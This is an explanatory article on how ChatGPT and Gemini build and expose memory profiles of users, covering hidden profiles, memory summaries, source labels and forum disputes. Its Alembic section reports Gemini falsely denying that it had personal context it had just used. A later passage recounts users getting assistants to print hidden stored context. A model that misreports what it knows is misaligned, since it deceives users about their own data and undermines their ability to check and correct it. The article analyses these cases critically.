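Willison first noticed the new feature when ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay" to a picture of his dog. The picture also had the sea in the background and a pelican flying past. When he told ChatGPT to "ditch the sign", it also removed the sea and the pelican, and the setting looked much more like the one in his photograph.

His printed profile suggests where the rest may have come from. One entry placed him in Half Moon Bay, based on chats about local elections, restaurants, travel and "nature (especially pelicans)". Another described him as an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans. A request involving a pelican would fit both. This explanation is likely but unproven, because he printed the profile some weeks after making the picture and did not repeat the request with memory off. An image model might also add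 a coast to anyone's pelican picture.

In the second incident, Willison gave o3 an ambiguous photograph of his neighbourhood and asked it to work out where he had taken it. He then realised that ChatGPT had access to previous chats that showed he was in Half Moon Bay. If the model named the right area, he could not know whether it had reasoned from the plants and buildings or used his chat history. He had to rerun the test.

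The metadata in the printout surprised Willison most. It classified 30 of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as "bad interaction quality", which leaves 82 without either rating. The text did not define quality, which might have meant how well ChatGPT had answered, how satisfied Willison had seemed or how he had phrased his messages. He could not find out which nine were rated bad, or whether the model treated him differently because of the count.

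Willison did not object to everything in the profile. He had worried that an occasional silly request, such as asking ChatGPT to be a Russian walrus, would influence later chats too much. The walrus did appear, but alongside a note that he always expected practical content beneath the playful tone. He conceded that the model had "quite good taste" in how it summarised him. He objected to losing control over the model's context window. He had spent years learning to choose exactly what went into it, and OpenAI was now adding pages of text without asking him. He had been content with the 2024 version, whose notes he could browse and delete.

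He also concluded that archiving a conversation would keep it out of future chats. But OpenAI now tells people on its help page to remove unwanted information from archived chats as well as regular ones, so archiving is not a safe way to make ChatGPT forget something.

### Why two people get different answers

Language models choose words partly at random, so two people who type the same question may get different replies. Without profiles, they could still expect similar sets of replies if they each asked enough times, but profiles can make those sets differ. If Willison and a stranger each ask a hundred times for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, his pictures may contain more signs for Half Moon Bay than hers, and further repetition will not remove the difference. Neither of them can see the profile text that causes it. Rehberger warned that profiles might prevent people from reproducing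 strange ChatGPT behaviour they read about on social media.

The same person can also get different results over time, because the profile changes every few days and the block of recent chats changes with each new conversation. A question repeated a week later therefore comes with different hidden text. If someone asks ChatGPT the same question in ten new chats, the model may have the first nine copies in its context window when it answers the tenth, which can alter the answer. Rehberger's inquiry had a similar effect when his chats about memory led the model to invent the memory wipes.

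From 16 April 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT use memories when it wrote web search queries, so two people asking for a restaurant recommendation might get answers based on different search results.

This makes complaints harder to investigate. Jain and Park measured sycophancy and also found that models tend to mirror the user's point of view, according to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. Both behaviors may depend on the account. Suppose a user reports that ChatGPT keeps endorsing a bad plan. A tester who pastes the same message into a new account has an empty profile, may get a sensible reply, and could wrongly conclude that the report was exaggerated. To repeat the original conditions, the tester would need the profile as it stood at the time, which the user could not open or send.

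Users could avoid most of these problems with a temporary chat, which in 2025 neither used nor updated memory. A temporary chat provides a clean baseline, but it shows how ChatGPT behaves without a profile, and the complaint may be about how it behaves with one. OpenAI also released its o3-pro model in June 2025 with temporary chats disabled because of a technical problem, even though the model could use memory to personalise replies.

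### The case for an automatic profile, and for hiding it

OpenAI justified the new design by arguing that people should not have to keep notes. In 2026, it compared the saved-memories version of ChatGPT to a person who jots down a little and forgets the rest. The notes also went out of date. Khemani criticises the profile's errors but agrees with OpenAI about the list. When he gave his talk in San Francisco, his list still mentioned an upcoming trip to Bengaluru, and he felt that seeing each note appear made users responsible for managing them. Audits of exported accounts found that ChatGPT had written most notes without being asked, so users were mainly left to delete the ones they didn't want.

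Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, OpenAI's personalization lead, gave Axios an example of how continuity could help. Before she took a trip, a nurse recommended four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended five, taking into account lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed that the fifth was a good idea. Someone writing a list of useful facts for an assistant might easily have left those results out. This is a single story from someone who worked on the product, but the benefit is plausible. Willison accepted that the feature made ChatGPT work more like many people already assumed it did.

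The same example involves health information. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it would steer ChatGPT away from remembering such information unless the user asked. People may want an assistant to recall a medical result before a trip but not while they are writing a job application. Axios calls this mixing of work, family and other parts of life "context collapse." Its reporter had asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered and received one with a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married. The ring might have come from an old chat or from the image model's tendencies, and the reporter could not tell which because there was no profile to open.

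None of these benefits requires hiding the profile from users. ChatGPT could have written it automatically and still let people read it, as Claude did with its summary from September 2025. OpenAI did not explain in its April and June 2025 notices why it chose not to let users read the profile.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, offered one possible reason for hiding such profiles. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted on 29 April, he recalled that when his team first shipped memory, they planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but "quickly learned that people are ridiculously sensitive". Users who were told they had "narcissistic tendencies" protested that they did not, and the team "had to hide it". *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Parakhin argued with his team about this until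 they showed him his own profile, which upset him badly.

Willison says Parakhin was talking about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which had its own chatbot, while The Decoder applies the remark to ChatGPT. Bing is more likely, because Parakhin worked for Microsoft and referred to his own team, so his account is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives. He gave no figures for how many people objected. He posted the remark while OpenAI was withdrawing an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, and he connected the two, saying that users' reactions to their profiles also led to "extreme sycophancy RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. He added that a model trained to flatter stays that way even with memory off.

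One problem with this story as a defence of hiding profiles is that some of the people who protested may have been right. A chatbot can easily be mistaken when it infers a personality disorder or a character flaw from someone's messages. Hiding the inference avoids the embarrassment, but the inference can still affect replies. The team could have stopped the system from writing such judgements, or shown users the rest of their profiles. The entries that Rehberger and Willison published from their ChatGPT profiles were much milder, mostly about their interests and technical skills, and it is hard to see why OpenAI would have needed to protect them from those.

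### Project-only memory

In his May post, Willison asked for a way to keep subjects separate. He imagined a project for learning woodworking from a pangolin, with its own memory, which would not affect serious work. Rehberger made a similar suggestion. ChatGPT already had projects, which are folders that hold chats, files and instructions on one subject. In June 2025, OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to refer to past chats within them.

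On 22 August, OpenAI introduced project-only memory, and Willison added a note to his post saying this was exactly what he had wanted. A user chooses the option when creating a project. ChatGPT can then draw on other conversations in the project, but it does not use saved memories from outside the project or carry anything from the project into other chats. At first, the option was available only on the website and in the Windows app. Free users could not use it until 3 September, when OpenAI opened projects to them.

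Willison could have prevented both of his problems by keeping pelican pictures in one project and photo-location tests in another, but only if he had anticipated them. His profile linked him to Half Moon Bay through ordinary chats about restaurants and local elections, which few people would think to isolate. The option also required memory to be on for the account, so it did not suit someone who wanted memory in only one project. And if a tester repeated trials in the same project, the earlier ones would still influence the later ones.

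Project-only memory let users choose which conversations could affect one another, but it did not let them read what ChatGPT had concluded from those conversations. Subscribers had no page showing even a summary of those conclusions until June 2026.

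## ChatGPT's memory summary and source labels from June 2026

By the spring of 2026, ChatGPT subscribers could read their list of saved memories but not the profile ChatGPT also kept on them. On 4 June, OpenAI began moving them to a new system, "improved memory", in which the profile is the main memory and the list is "legacy". OpenAI still calls the background process that writes the profile "dreaming". It said dreaming had never been good enough to work without saved memories, and now calls it a "shared memory foundation for all users". Users on the new system also got the memory summary, fourteen months after ChatGPT started using profiles.

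### How dreaming keeps a profile current

The bio tool wrote its notes during a conversation, whereas dreaming revises the profile in the background, using many chats at once. OpenAI gave no schedule for these revisions in its announcement and did not publish an example of the full text they produce. It reported that serving dreaming to free users now takes about a fifth of the computing power it previously did, which made a wider release practical. OpenAI also said that Plus and Pro users got twice as much memory capacity.

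In OpenAI's example, dreaming rewrites the memory of the July trip to Singapore in the past tense once the trip is over. In the company's demonstration, a user who is back from the trip asks for a takeaway that is still open tonight. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT answers as if the user were still in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and recommends 24-hour restaurants there. With a current memory, it suggests places near the user's home in California and gives their Saturday closing times.

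Saved notes could also conflict. Thurrott (2026) quotes an OpenAI FAQ's example of a list containing both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". A model that relied on the first note might recommend a long run to an injured user. A process that reads both can instead write that the user was training for a marathon before spraining an ankle.

But this requires deciding which statements are still true, and dreaming does that without asking the user. If the user cancelled the Singapore trip and never told ChatGPT, a rewrite based on the calendar alone would record a trip that did not happen. OpenAI does not explain whether the process checks that a planned event took place before recording it as past. The 2025 version had already recorded a trip to Turkey that Khemani had only considered.

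A mistaken rewrite is harder to recognise than an outdated note because it looks up to date. If a note dated May reads "The user is traveling to Singapore in July", anyone who reads it in September can see that it is out of date, and it is still an accurate record of what the user said. With a mistaken rewrite, the reader cannot tell that the sentence began as a plan, or how definite the plan was. Users can recover the earlier wording from the original chat if they have not deleted it and can find it. OpenAI mentions version history as a possible feature of the saved list but not of the memory summary, so users may have no way to see what their summary previously contained.

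### Three tests of how well ChatGPT uses memory

OpenAI compared the 2024 list, the 2025 combination of list and profile, and the 2026 profile on three abilities. It tested recall by giving the model prompts that required a fact about the user and checking whether the reply used it correctly. In a similar example from the announcement, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. ChatGPT explains the compatibility rules for several brands when it has no memory, but with memory it recommends a part that fits the user's Sony camera, housing and flash.

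The second test checked whether ChatGPT followed users' preferences, such as by giving vegetarian meal ideas to a vegetarian who asks for some. The third used prompts whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. The scores in the table come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026). Neither outlet gives a 2024 figure for staying current.

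| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and the first version of dreaming | 2026: new version of dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Between 2025 and 2026, failure rates fell by nearly half, from 32% to 17% on facts and from 48% to 25% on staying current. The new system still failed 29% of the preference tests, so a vegetarian might still get a meal plan that includes meat.

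OpenAI ran the tests itself and did not state in the announcement how many prompts it used or whether the same language model answered for all three systems. If a newer model answered for 2026, some of the gain may be unrelated to memory. The recall test may also have disadvantaged the list. If the prompts drew on facts from anywhere in a user's chats, the 2024 system would have failed whenever ChatGPT had not saved the fact, even if it used its saved notes reliably. OpenAI reports no separate score for facts that users had deliberately saved, which would be the most useful figure for anyone deciding whether to give up the list.

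None of the three tests measures whether users can understand or correct the memory. OpenAI comes closest by including instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences that ChatGPT should follow, but a model can obey that instruction without revealing what the profile contains about Stan. To test legibility, researchers could put a false statement into each participant's profile, count how many people find and correct it, and check whether the correction remains after the next rewrite.

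### The memory summary

The Decoder describes the memory summary as prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can add information to it or tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up, and when. To correct the summary, they highlight a passage or type the change they want into a box at the bottom of the page. The "Don't mention this again" option does not delete the source of the information. On 12 June, OpenAI added a control that deletes the memories shown in the summary and turns memory off.

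The memory summary is an improvement on 2025, when subscribers had to trick ChatGPT into printing their profiles. If the summary had existed then and had included the trip to Turkey, Khemani could have found the mistake in the settings and corrected it by writing one sentence.

The summary is a shortened version of a profile that users still cannot open. Dreaming condenses the chats into the profile, and the summary condenses the profile, so a detail can disappear at either step. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary is incomplete, so when a fact is missing, the user cannot tell whether ChatGPT never stored it, dropped it in a rewrite, or still has it and uses it. With the saved list, a user who did not find a note knew that it did not exist, though ChatGPT's chat-history profile might still have contained the information.

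In the forum post *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, the user chiemi_baba reported that ChatGPT could sometimes still retrieve memories saved on 21 February 2026, but not ones from 28 July 2025. Another forum member suggested that this might be intended, since OpenAI's FAQ mentioned recency and how often a user discusses a topic, but could not find out how much weight either factor had. Two dates are too few to establish that ChatGPT drops older memories, and the post does not make clear which memory system the account used.

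OpenAI tells users to ask ChatGPT if they want more detail than the summary provides. It gave the same advice in 2025, and the answer may still be incomplete or invented.

Depending on the user's plan and country, ChatGPT's memory can now also draw on files in the user's library and on connected apps such as Gmail. The summary could therefore include something the user never typed into ChatGPT, such as a hotel booking from an email. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't describe any link from a sentence in the summary to the chat, file or message it came from. Users have to rely mainly on the labels under individual replies to find out where information came from.

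### Source labels under replies

OpenAI introduced source labels on all its consumer plans on 5 May 2026, a month before the summary. A user who selects the "Sources" icon below a reply can see relevant past chats, saved memories and custom instructions, which are standing directions the user writes for ChatGPT. Plus and Pro users may also see files and emails. From there, users can correct or delete a saved memory, delete a past chat, or mark a source as not relevant.

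One of OpenAI's examples shows why source labels are useful. A user asks for help with their Singapore trip, and ChatGPT plans it around their fondness for wildlife photography, need for strong air conditioning and preference for quiet dinners. It also ranks hawker centres, the city's food courts, last of five suggestions because the user supposedly dislikes cramped solo seating. OpenAI's description of the user doesn't mention this dislike. A label linking to the right conversation would show whether the user had complained about a crowded counter in an earlier chat or the system had inferred the dislike from the preference for quiet dinners.

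In that example ChatGPT gives its reason in the reply, so the user knows to ask about it. A label matters more when memory changes a recommendation and the reply does not mention it. OpenAI promised in May to make the labels more comprehensive, but still warned on its help page in late October that they can be incomplete. On the same page, OpenAI says only that labels "may appear" when ChatGPT uses personal context, so ChatGPT may still have used memory in a reply without a label.

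Source labels are probably more reliable for retrieved passages than for the profile. When ChatGPT searches old chats and copies a passage into the context window, it can record which chat the passage came from. When the model receives a whole profile, it processes all the sentences together, and no simple record shows which of them affected the answer. OpenAI does not list the profile itself as a possible source, and has not explained whether a reply based on the profile will cite the chats that dreaming used to write the profile.

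The labels also disappear when a user shares a conversation through a link. This protects private information, since a label might reveal the title of a chat about a divorce. But a user who shares a link to get help with a strange reply has to copy the labels separately.

Since 27 August, users have had a better way to test how memory affects ChatGPT's answers. Temporary chats used to exclude memory, but OpenAI now offers a personalised version that can use existing memories without creating new ones. To check whether memory is affecting ChatGPT's advice, users can ask the same question several times in both personalised and unpersonalised temporary chats. Temporary chats stay out of the history unless the user saves them, so earlier attempts should not influence later ones, as they could in ordinary chats. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of a single memory, but it gives users some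 evidence that does not depend on OpenAI's labels.

### The dispute over exact entries

After the June launch, some users protested on OpenAI's community forum. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user named Deltarune argued that an automatic summary is an interpretation of past chats and cannot preserve exact details, exceptions or priorities as well as a saved note. They wanted the summary to be an optional addition to saved memories.

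Someone who replied had been using saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer". Their notes told ChatGPT, among other things, when to ask clarifying questions and to patch drafts instead of rewriting them. They complained that they could no longer tell what information the model had and what it was inferring. They had also noticed more flattering and overly agreeable replies since the change. Memory might have caused this, but OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model on 28 May and 24 June, and either update could have changed its tone.

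Another contributor called saved memories "the database" and the summary "the dashboard". They feared that detailed notes on medication, supplements and follow-up dates would shrink to a line about insomnia and sleep medication, or that a business's stock, prices and certificates would become "the user works in jewelry". These examples were illustrations and did not come from a real summary, so they do not show how much detail ChatGPT had lost. The comparison still fits the new system, where the profile is something like a database behind the summary, but users cannot open it.

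Several people asked for a history of changes, a way to export their memories, and pinned memories that the system could not rewrite or merge. In *Memory Summary Cannot Replace Saved Memories for Power Users and Business Workspaces*, the administrator of a company account asked for similar features, and for control over any migration before OpenAI removed the list. The administrator said that colleagues in law or accounting need ChatGPT to remember precise working rules, and that uploading a file of those rules at the start of every chat would defeat the purpose of memory.

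OpenAI and its critics were partly talking about different kinds of memory. Rewriting memories helps with facts that change, such as where someone is, but it can distort a rule in which the user may have chosen each word for a reason. If a profile turned "Change only the passages I mark" into "prefers light editing", ChatGPT could then make light edits to passages the user hadn't marked.

Custom instructions can hold exact rules of this kind because the user writes them directly. The person with the configuration notes objected that they offered too little room. On 15 July, OpenAI raised the limit for Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education users from 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words) to 5,000 (roughly 800 words). This is enough for many rules about style and procedure, but not for years of notes about clients or medical appointments.

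Someone signing as "Mark G.", apparently from OpenAI's support staff, replied twice in Deltarune's forum thread. Mark G. first wrote that the summary was "not intended to replace Saved Memories", then in the second reply acknowledged confusion about what ChatGPT remembers and said the team had received the complaints for review. The claim about saved memories is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other publications. When OpenAI tested the new version of dreaming, it didn't list saved memories as part of the system, and in its release notes it tells people who prefer the list how to "revert" to it.

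The reply is correct in the narrow sense that the list still exists. According to OpenAI, users can select "Saved memories" in the memory settings "where the option is available", and later choose "Try improved memory" to switch back. But they have to choose between a list of exact entries and a profile that updates itself, and most of the critics wanted both. One critic also worried that "legacy" meant OpenAI would eventually withdraw the list. OpenAI gave no date for withdrawing it in its release notes up to 30 October.

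### The missing chat-history switch

Users who return to the saved memories list may not get back the controls that used to come with it. In 2025, a user could keep saved memories on and turn "Reference chat history" off, so that only the saved memories carried over into new conversations. Several contributors to *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories* reported that the "Reference chat history" switch had disappeared and that they could see only a general memory switch and a button for managing saved memories. One had looked for the missing switch on the web, in the PC app and on Android.

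Some of them also reported that ChatGPT was mixing up their conversations. A user developing ideas for a project found that it kept inserting settings and theories from an unrelated chat, although these were in neither the saved memories nor the project's files. Another contributor had suggested telling ChatGPT to treat every conversation as isolated, but the user with the project found that such instructions did not prevent the problem.

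OpenAI's support service first told one of these users that the switch was still available. After receiving screenshots, it replied that the switch should be there and that something appeared to be wrong. It then asked for a screen recording and a log of the app's network traffic. The user insisted that OpenAI had removed the option and that this was not a bug. The thread ends without a solution.

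OpenAI's help pages do not settle the question either. The page about saved memories still describes two settings that users can change at any time. The main memory page, as of late October, lists "Reference chat history" among controls that may be available depending on the version of memory, and introduces its instructions with "If your settings include". This more cautious wording fits the forum reports better. Some accounts probably have the switch and others do not, so users have to check their own settings.

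If the switch is missing and ChatGPT still uses past chats, a user who goes back to the list to read everything ChatGPT remembers would still have a profile but lose even the partial summary of it. Turning memory off completely would stop ChatGPT from using past chats, but also from using the saved notes. Even then, OpenAI may make limited use of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, separately from personalisation.

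Since 14 August, users have also been able to switch an existing project to project-only memory. This setting excludes saved memories as well as unrelated chats, so one contributor to the thread complained of having to copy the same information into every project by hand.

zhuxioangkai, in *Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats*, asked for a memory switch on each conversation. The forum reply was that no such switch existed for chats kept in the history. OpenAI has since introduced something close to it. On 20 October it began releasing locked chats, which users open with a PIN or their device's own security. Messages sent while a chat is locked do not personalise regular chats. The locked chat can still use regular memory, however, and if the user later unlocks it permanently, the whole conversation may become available to memory.

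### How far the new system has spread

The June release began with Plus and Pro users in the United States. OpenAI planned to add other countries, free accounts and Go, its cheapest subscription, over the following weeks. On 12 June, OpenAI said the new memory, including the summary, was still rolling out across plans and countries, and that it would notify users in ChatGPT when they received it. Over the next four and a half months, OpenAI did not announce in its release notes that the rollout was complete. In late October, it still advised people on its help page that a setting they could not find might not be available for their account yet.

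## Google Gemini: from saved info to past chats and connected apps

Google also started with a list that users could read. On 19 November 2024, it gave subscribers to Gemini Advanced, then its paid plan, a page called "Saved info", according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests*. Subscribers could type facts into the page or tell Gemini in a chat to remember them, and could view, edit or delete any entry. Free users began to get the page on 28 February 2025, as Android Authority's *Gemini will now also remember free users' preferences* (2025) reported.

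Google's help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples of user requests, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car." OpenAI also described its list in terms of user requests, although ChatGPT wrote most of the notes unprompted, so Google's examples don't prove that users chose everything on Google's list. But Gemini users could reword an entry directly, which OpenAI did not mention as an option when it launched ChatGPT's list.

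Google promised from the start to show users when Gemini used a saved entry, about a year and a half before ChatGPT had source labels. According to the help page, "Your saved info" usually appears among the sources at the bottom of a reply that draws on the list. As Google describes it, the label refers to the whole list, so it would not show which entry Gemini used. Google also warns that Gemini occasionally shows the label by mistake.

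### Past chats, first on request and then by default

On 13 February 2025, Gemini Advanced subscribers got a second kind of memory. Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* that Gemini could use relevant earlier conversations when someone asked about a topic they had already discussed or wanted a summary of an old chat. Users usually knew this retrieval was happening because they had asked for it. Citron wrote that Gemini "may indicate" when it used past chats. In March 2025, Google also began an experiment that let Gemini use a person's Google Search history, with their permission.

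Google made the larger change on 13 August 2025, when *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced a setting that let Gemini learn from past conversations. Google switched it on by default. In one of the post's examples, a user who has discussed a comic book asks for a birthday party theme "unique to me", and Gemini suggests a party based on their favourite character. The user does not have to mention the comic book or ask Gemini to look anything up.

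According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Temporary Chat' and 'personal context'*, the feature was available to free and paying users, starting with one model in selected countries. Google expected to reach the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland within weeks, but a help page that a user quoted that November still excluded all three. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) names consent as the legal basis under EU and UK data-protection law for Memory, as the feature is now called. So Google, like OpenAI, turned on memory of past chats for many users elsewhere without asking them first.

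On the new "Personal context" settings page, users could read each saved entry, but they could only turn the use of past chats on or off. Someone who had saved "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and later started eating fish could edit that sentence. If Gemini had instead inferred the diet from old chats, no page showed the user that inference. They could turn the feature off, find and delete those chats, or tell Gemini about the change, with no guarantee that it would apply the correction.

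On the same day, Google introduced temporary chats, which it keeps for up to 72 hours.

### The Alembic incident

In November 2025, a developer who posts as JakaJancar asked Gemini a basic programming question. Gemini ended its answer by mentioning the developer's earlier use of Alembic, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. The developer described what happened next in a blog post titled *I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up*.

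*Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data* summarizes and quotes a post by the developer JakaJancar. According to the post, Gemini at first denied having access to personal information. JakaJancar then clicked "Show thinking", which displays reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Programmers on the forum Hacker News discussed one line of it, in a thread that frontpage reproduces: "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence." According to the text that followed, the key was to acknowledge only information from the current conversation.

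Several people in the thread thought Google had only tried to stop Gemini from bringing up personal data clumsily. One imagined asking what to feed a dog and getting a reply that began by citing a `user_context` record of the owner's husky. Another pointed out that someone else might be looking at the screen when the assistant mentioned a user's history of suicidal thoughts. Such an instruction would be sensible, but bad wording could still lead to a false denial. If Google had told Gemini never to mention the stored context unless the user brought it up, the model might have applied that rule even to this developer, who had asked about the previous reply without using the word "context". These commenters were guessing at the instruction, but their explanation is more plausible than Google planning to deceive people about a feature it had announced on its own blog.

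JakaJancar replied that the title was not meant to accuse Google of a cover-up, "but Gemini in this specific conversation clearly was" covering something up. Another commenter objected that the most anyone could conclude was that this appeared in the reasoning text. A model generates that text in the same way as its answers, so it may not describe what caused them. When one person asked Gemini why a rabbit kept sitting in the same place outside, the displayed reasoning referred to a "fluffy new resident" on "my lawn", although Gemini has no lawn. The line about not divulging a source could also be invented, and a model might well have produced it while continuing a conversation in which it already appeared to be hiding something.

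This uncertainty makes it harder to explain why Gemini denied having the information, but the denial was probably false either way. Gemini had just told the developer about their past use of Alembic, while Google was switching on a feature that supplies such details. Gemini could have guessed correctly, since many Python programmers use Alembic, but it would be odd to phrase a guess as a statement about the developer's history.

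The developer also wrote, "I know about the 'Personal Context' feature now", which suggests they had not known about it before. Without the slip about Alembic, someone who had never heard of the feature would have had little reason to doubt the denial.

### A possible look at the hidden profile

In the same thread, a user called spijdar described getting Gemini to print almost 3,000 words of its stored context. According to spijdar, the text began with the user's side of recent conversations, followed by a summary based on the past year that Google's system apparently maintained outside the chats. The summary contained more than 30 facts, each with a quotation from the user, a date and two tags, one for requests to forget something and the other for prohibited content.

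A later part of the text sorted these facts and discarded the prohibited ones, including conversations about mental health crises. A final part contained what Gemini could use if the user's request called for it. But the discarded facts were still in the text that the model received. If the printout was accurate, Google was relying on the model to obey an instruction to ignore sensitive material, when it could have left that material out. Spijdar also inferred that asking Gemini to forget something only added a note about the request.

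This account may be unreliable because it comes from one anonymous person, who did not publish the method and could not repeat it a few hours later. Spijdar admitted that some of the text might be invented, as entries in ChatGPT's printouts sometimes were. When spijdar asked about a fact tagged as prohibited, Gemini quickly refused, which is how the tag should work. This supports what spijdar reported, but it is weaker evidence than Rehberger had for ChatGPT, because he could compare two accounts.

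The hidden text reportedly included the user's words and the date behind each fact. If so, Google already had the information users would need to check an inference, and would only have had to display it.

### Better evidence than the assistant's answer

The developer could have investigated the Alembic remark without relying on Gemini's account of itself. Google had added a keyword search for past chats on 21 August 2025, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). A search for "Alembic" would probably have found the original conversation if it was still there. The developer could then have asked the programming question several more times with the past-chats setting on and off.

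Asking Gemini is a poor substitute for either check, because the model has to describe its own input while following instructions the user cannot see. Gemini's denial left out information it had just used, so the reply "I don't remember anything about you" doesn't prove that the assistant has no stored information.

### Gmail, Photos and context packing

Google's release notes list Personal Intelligence under 20 January 2026. The feature let paying subscribers in the United States connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini. These connections were off by default, unlike the past-chats setting. Once a user turned them on, Gemini could learn about that user from receipts, photographs and searches that were not intended for an assistant.

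According to *Building Personal Intelligence*, a technical paper from Google (Venkatachary, 2026), Gemini 3 can read at most one million tokens at once, and a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this context window "by orders of magnitude". If they came to 100 million tokens, at most 1% could fit, and the conversation also takes up space. Google calls its method for choosing what to include "context packing".

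In the paper's example, a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the booking, then looks for related information such as past restaurant reservations. These searches use dense retrieval, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. A search about hotels could then find an email that says only "your room is confirmed". The system selects and condenses the results to fit the context window, and the model uses them to write its recommendations. For general questions, Gemini skips most of this work and answers faster.

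The user sees the recommendations and perhaps some of the sources. Google promises only, on its product page, that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" information from connected apps. Even a correct reference leaves out whatever the search missed and whatever the system found but did not pass to the model. If the user cancelled the hotel, Gemini might accurately cite the confirmation email but never retrieve the cancellation, so the user would see a genuine source for a wrong answer. Venkatachary reports that the model often makes this kind of mistake, treating a record of a transaction as proof that it went ahead. For example, it may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it.

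Selection also limits what Gemini can report about the information it holds on a user. Venkatachary warns that users who ask for their personal information may not see all of it. For example, a request for a summary of last month's activities might return only a fraction of them. A system of this kind has to search for an answer to "What do you know about me?" and can report only what the search returns, so the answer may be incomplete even if the model has no instructions to withhold anything.

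Some of the errors the paper describes would be hard for users to trace. Gemini may infer that someone loves heavy metal from a receipt for concert tickets they bought for their brother. The user never told Gemini anything about music, so there is no chat to correct, and the user would have to work out that an old receipt was the cause. Gemini may also suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, because it does not always have a record of a divorce.

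Corrections do not always last. In one example, a user tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak, and it recommends a steakhouse a week later. Venkatachary says this happens more often with ambiguous prompts. The paper is useful for its description of the method and its frank list of faults, but it gives no figures for how often any of them occurs or how well the searches work.

Venkatachary also writes that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss such data if the user asks. Google warns in its October 2026 privacy notice that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise replies. Both statements can be true because using what someone said about an illness is different from guessing that they have one. If someone mentions a diagnosis to Gemini, it may still come up again in later replies.

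### More ways into memory

On 26 March 2026, Google began letting people import memories from other assistants and renamed "past chats" to "memories". Google's *Make the switch* describes a tool that gives users a prompt to copy from Gemini into their current assistant, which then writes a summary of what it knows about them. They paste that summary into Gemini. Anything the other assistant omits or invents can carry over, but users can read and correct the summary before they paste it. They can also upload their full chat history from the other assistant, which preserves what they wrote.

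Personal Intelligence did not work in Gemini Live, the voice mode, in March, but by June Live could use memories of past chats and information from some connected apps, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

Things that users had asked Gemini to remember had become harder to find than in 2024. In *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*, Oberoi and AssembleDebug (2026) reported on 26 October that asking Gemini was still the easiest way to check them. They found an unfinished "Remembered items" page in the app, meant for text and images that users had explicitly told Gemini to keep. Google's privacy notice from the same month mentions a way to manage saved information, but it now calls the old list "Instructions for Gemini" in most places, so that page may no longer include everything people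 save during a chat.

### Memory summary and the controls in late 2026

Since November 2026, some users have had a page that shows what Gemini has inferred about them. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported its release on 10 November. The page sorts details under headings such as background, relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or remove these details and view a history of changes. OpenAI does not mention a change history for ChatGPT's memory summary.

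Google officially limits the page to adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan, use Gemini in English, and have Memory and Keep Activity on. Keep Activity saves chats to a user's account. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (2026) also describes a release for paying US users. But Keverenge could open the page from a free account outside the US, in a browser but not in the mobile app. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, had the same experience with the website. Google has not explained this wider access, so it may not last.

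| What the user wants to do | Saved entry | Inference from past chats, before Memory summary | The same inference, with Memory summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it | Open the list | No page showed it | Open the summary, which may omit it |
| Correct it | Edit the entry | Tell Gemini in a chat | Edit the summary or type a change |
| Remove it | Delete the entry | Delete the chats or switch the feature off | Remove it from the summary, and delete the chats to stop Gemini using them |
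| See when Gemini uses it | Usually a label, sometimes a wrong one | Gemini "may indicate" past chats as a source | No promise of a label for each detail |

The page probably doesn't let users check exactly what Gemini knows, although Ellis writes that it does. Gemini generates the summary when the user opens it, and Google's notice describes it as what Gemini "understands about you", but Google doesn't say there that it matches the text the model receives. Neither Ellis nor Keverenge mentions links from the details to the chats or emails they came from. The summary includes information from connected apps, so without such links a user could find a taste for heavy metal listed there and not know that it came from the receipt.

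Ellis also tested deletion. She had told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in her summary in English. After she typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats", Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it could still mention that she had changed something about cats in her summary. It may have drawn this from the history of changes. The result also resembles spijdar's claim that a request to forget leaves a note behind, though one test a year later can't confirm that. If someone removed a pregnancy or a diagnosis, a similar trace would reveal much of what they wanted Gemini to forget.

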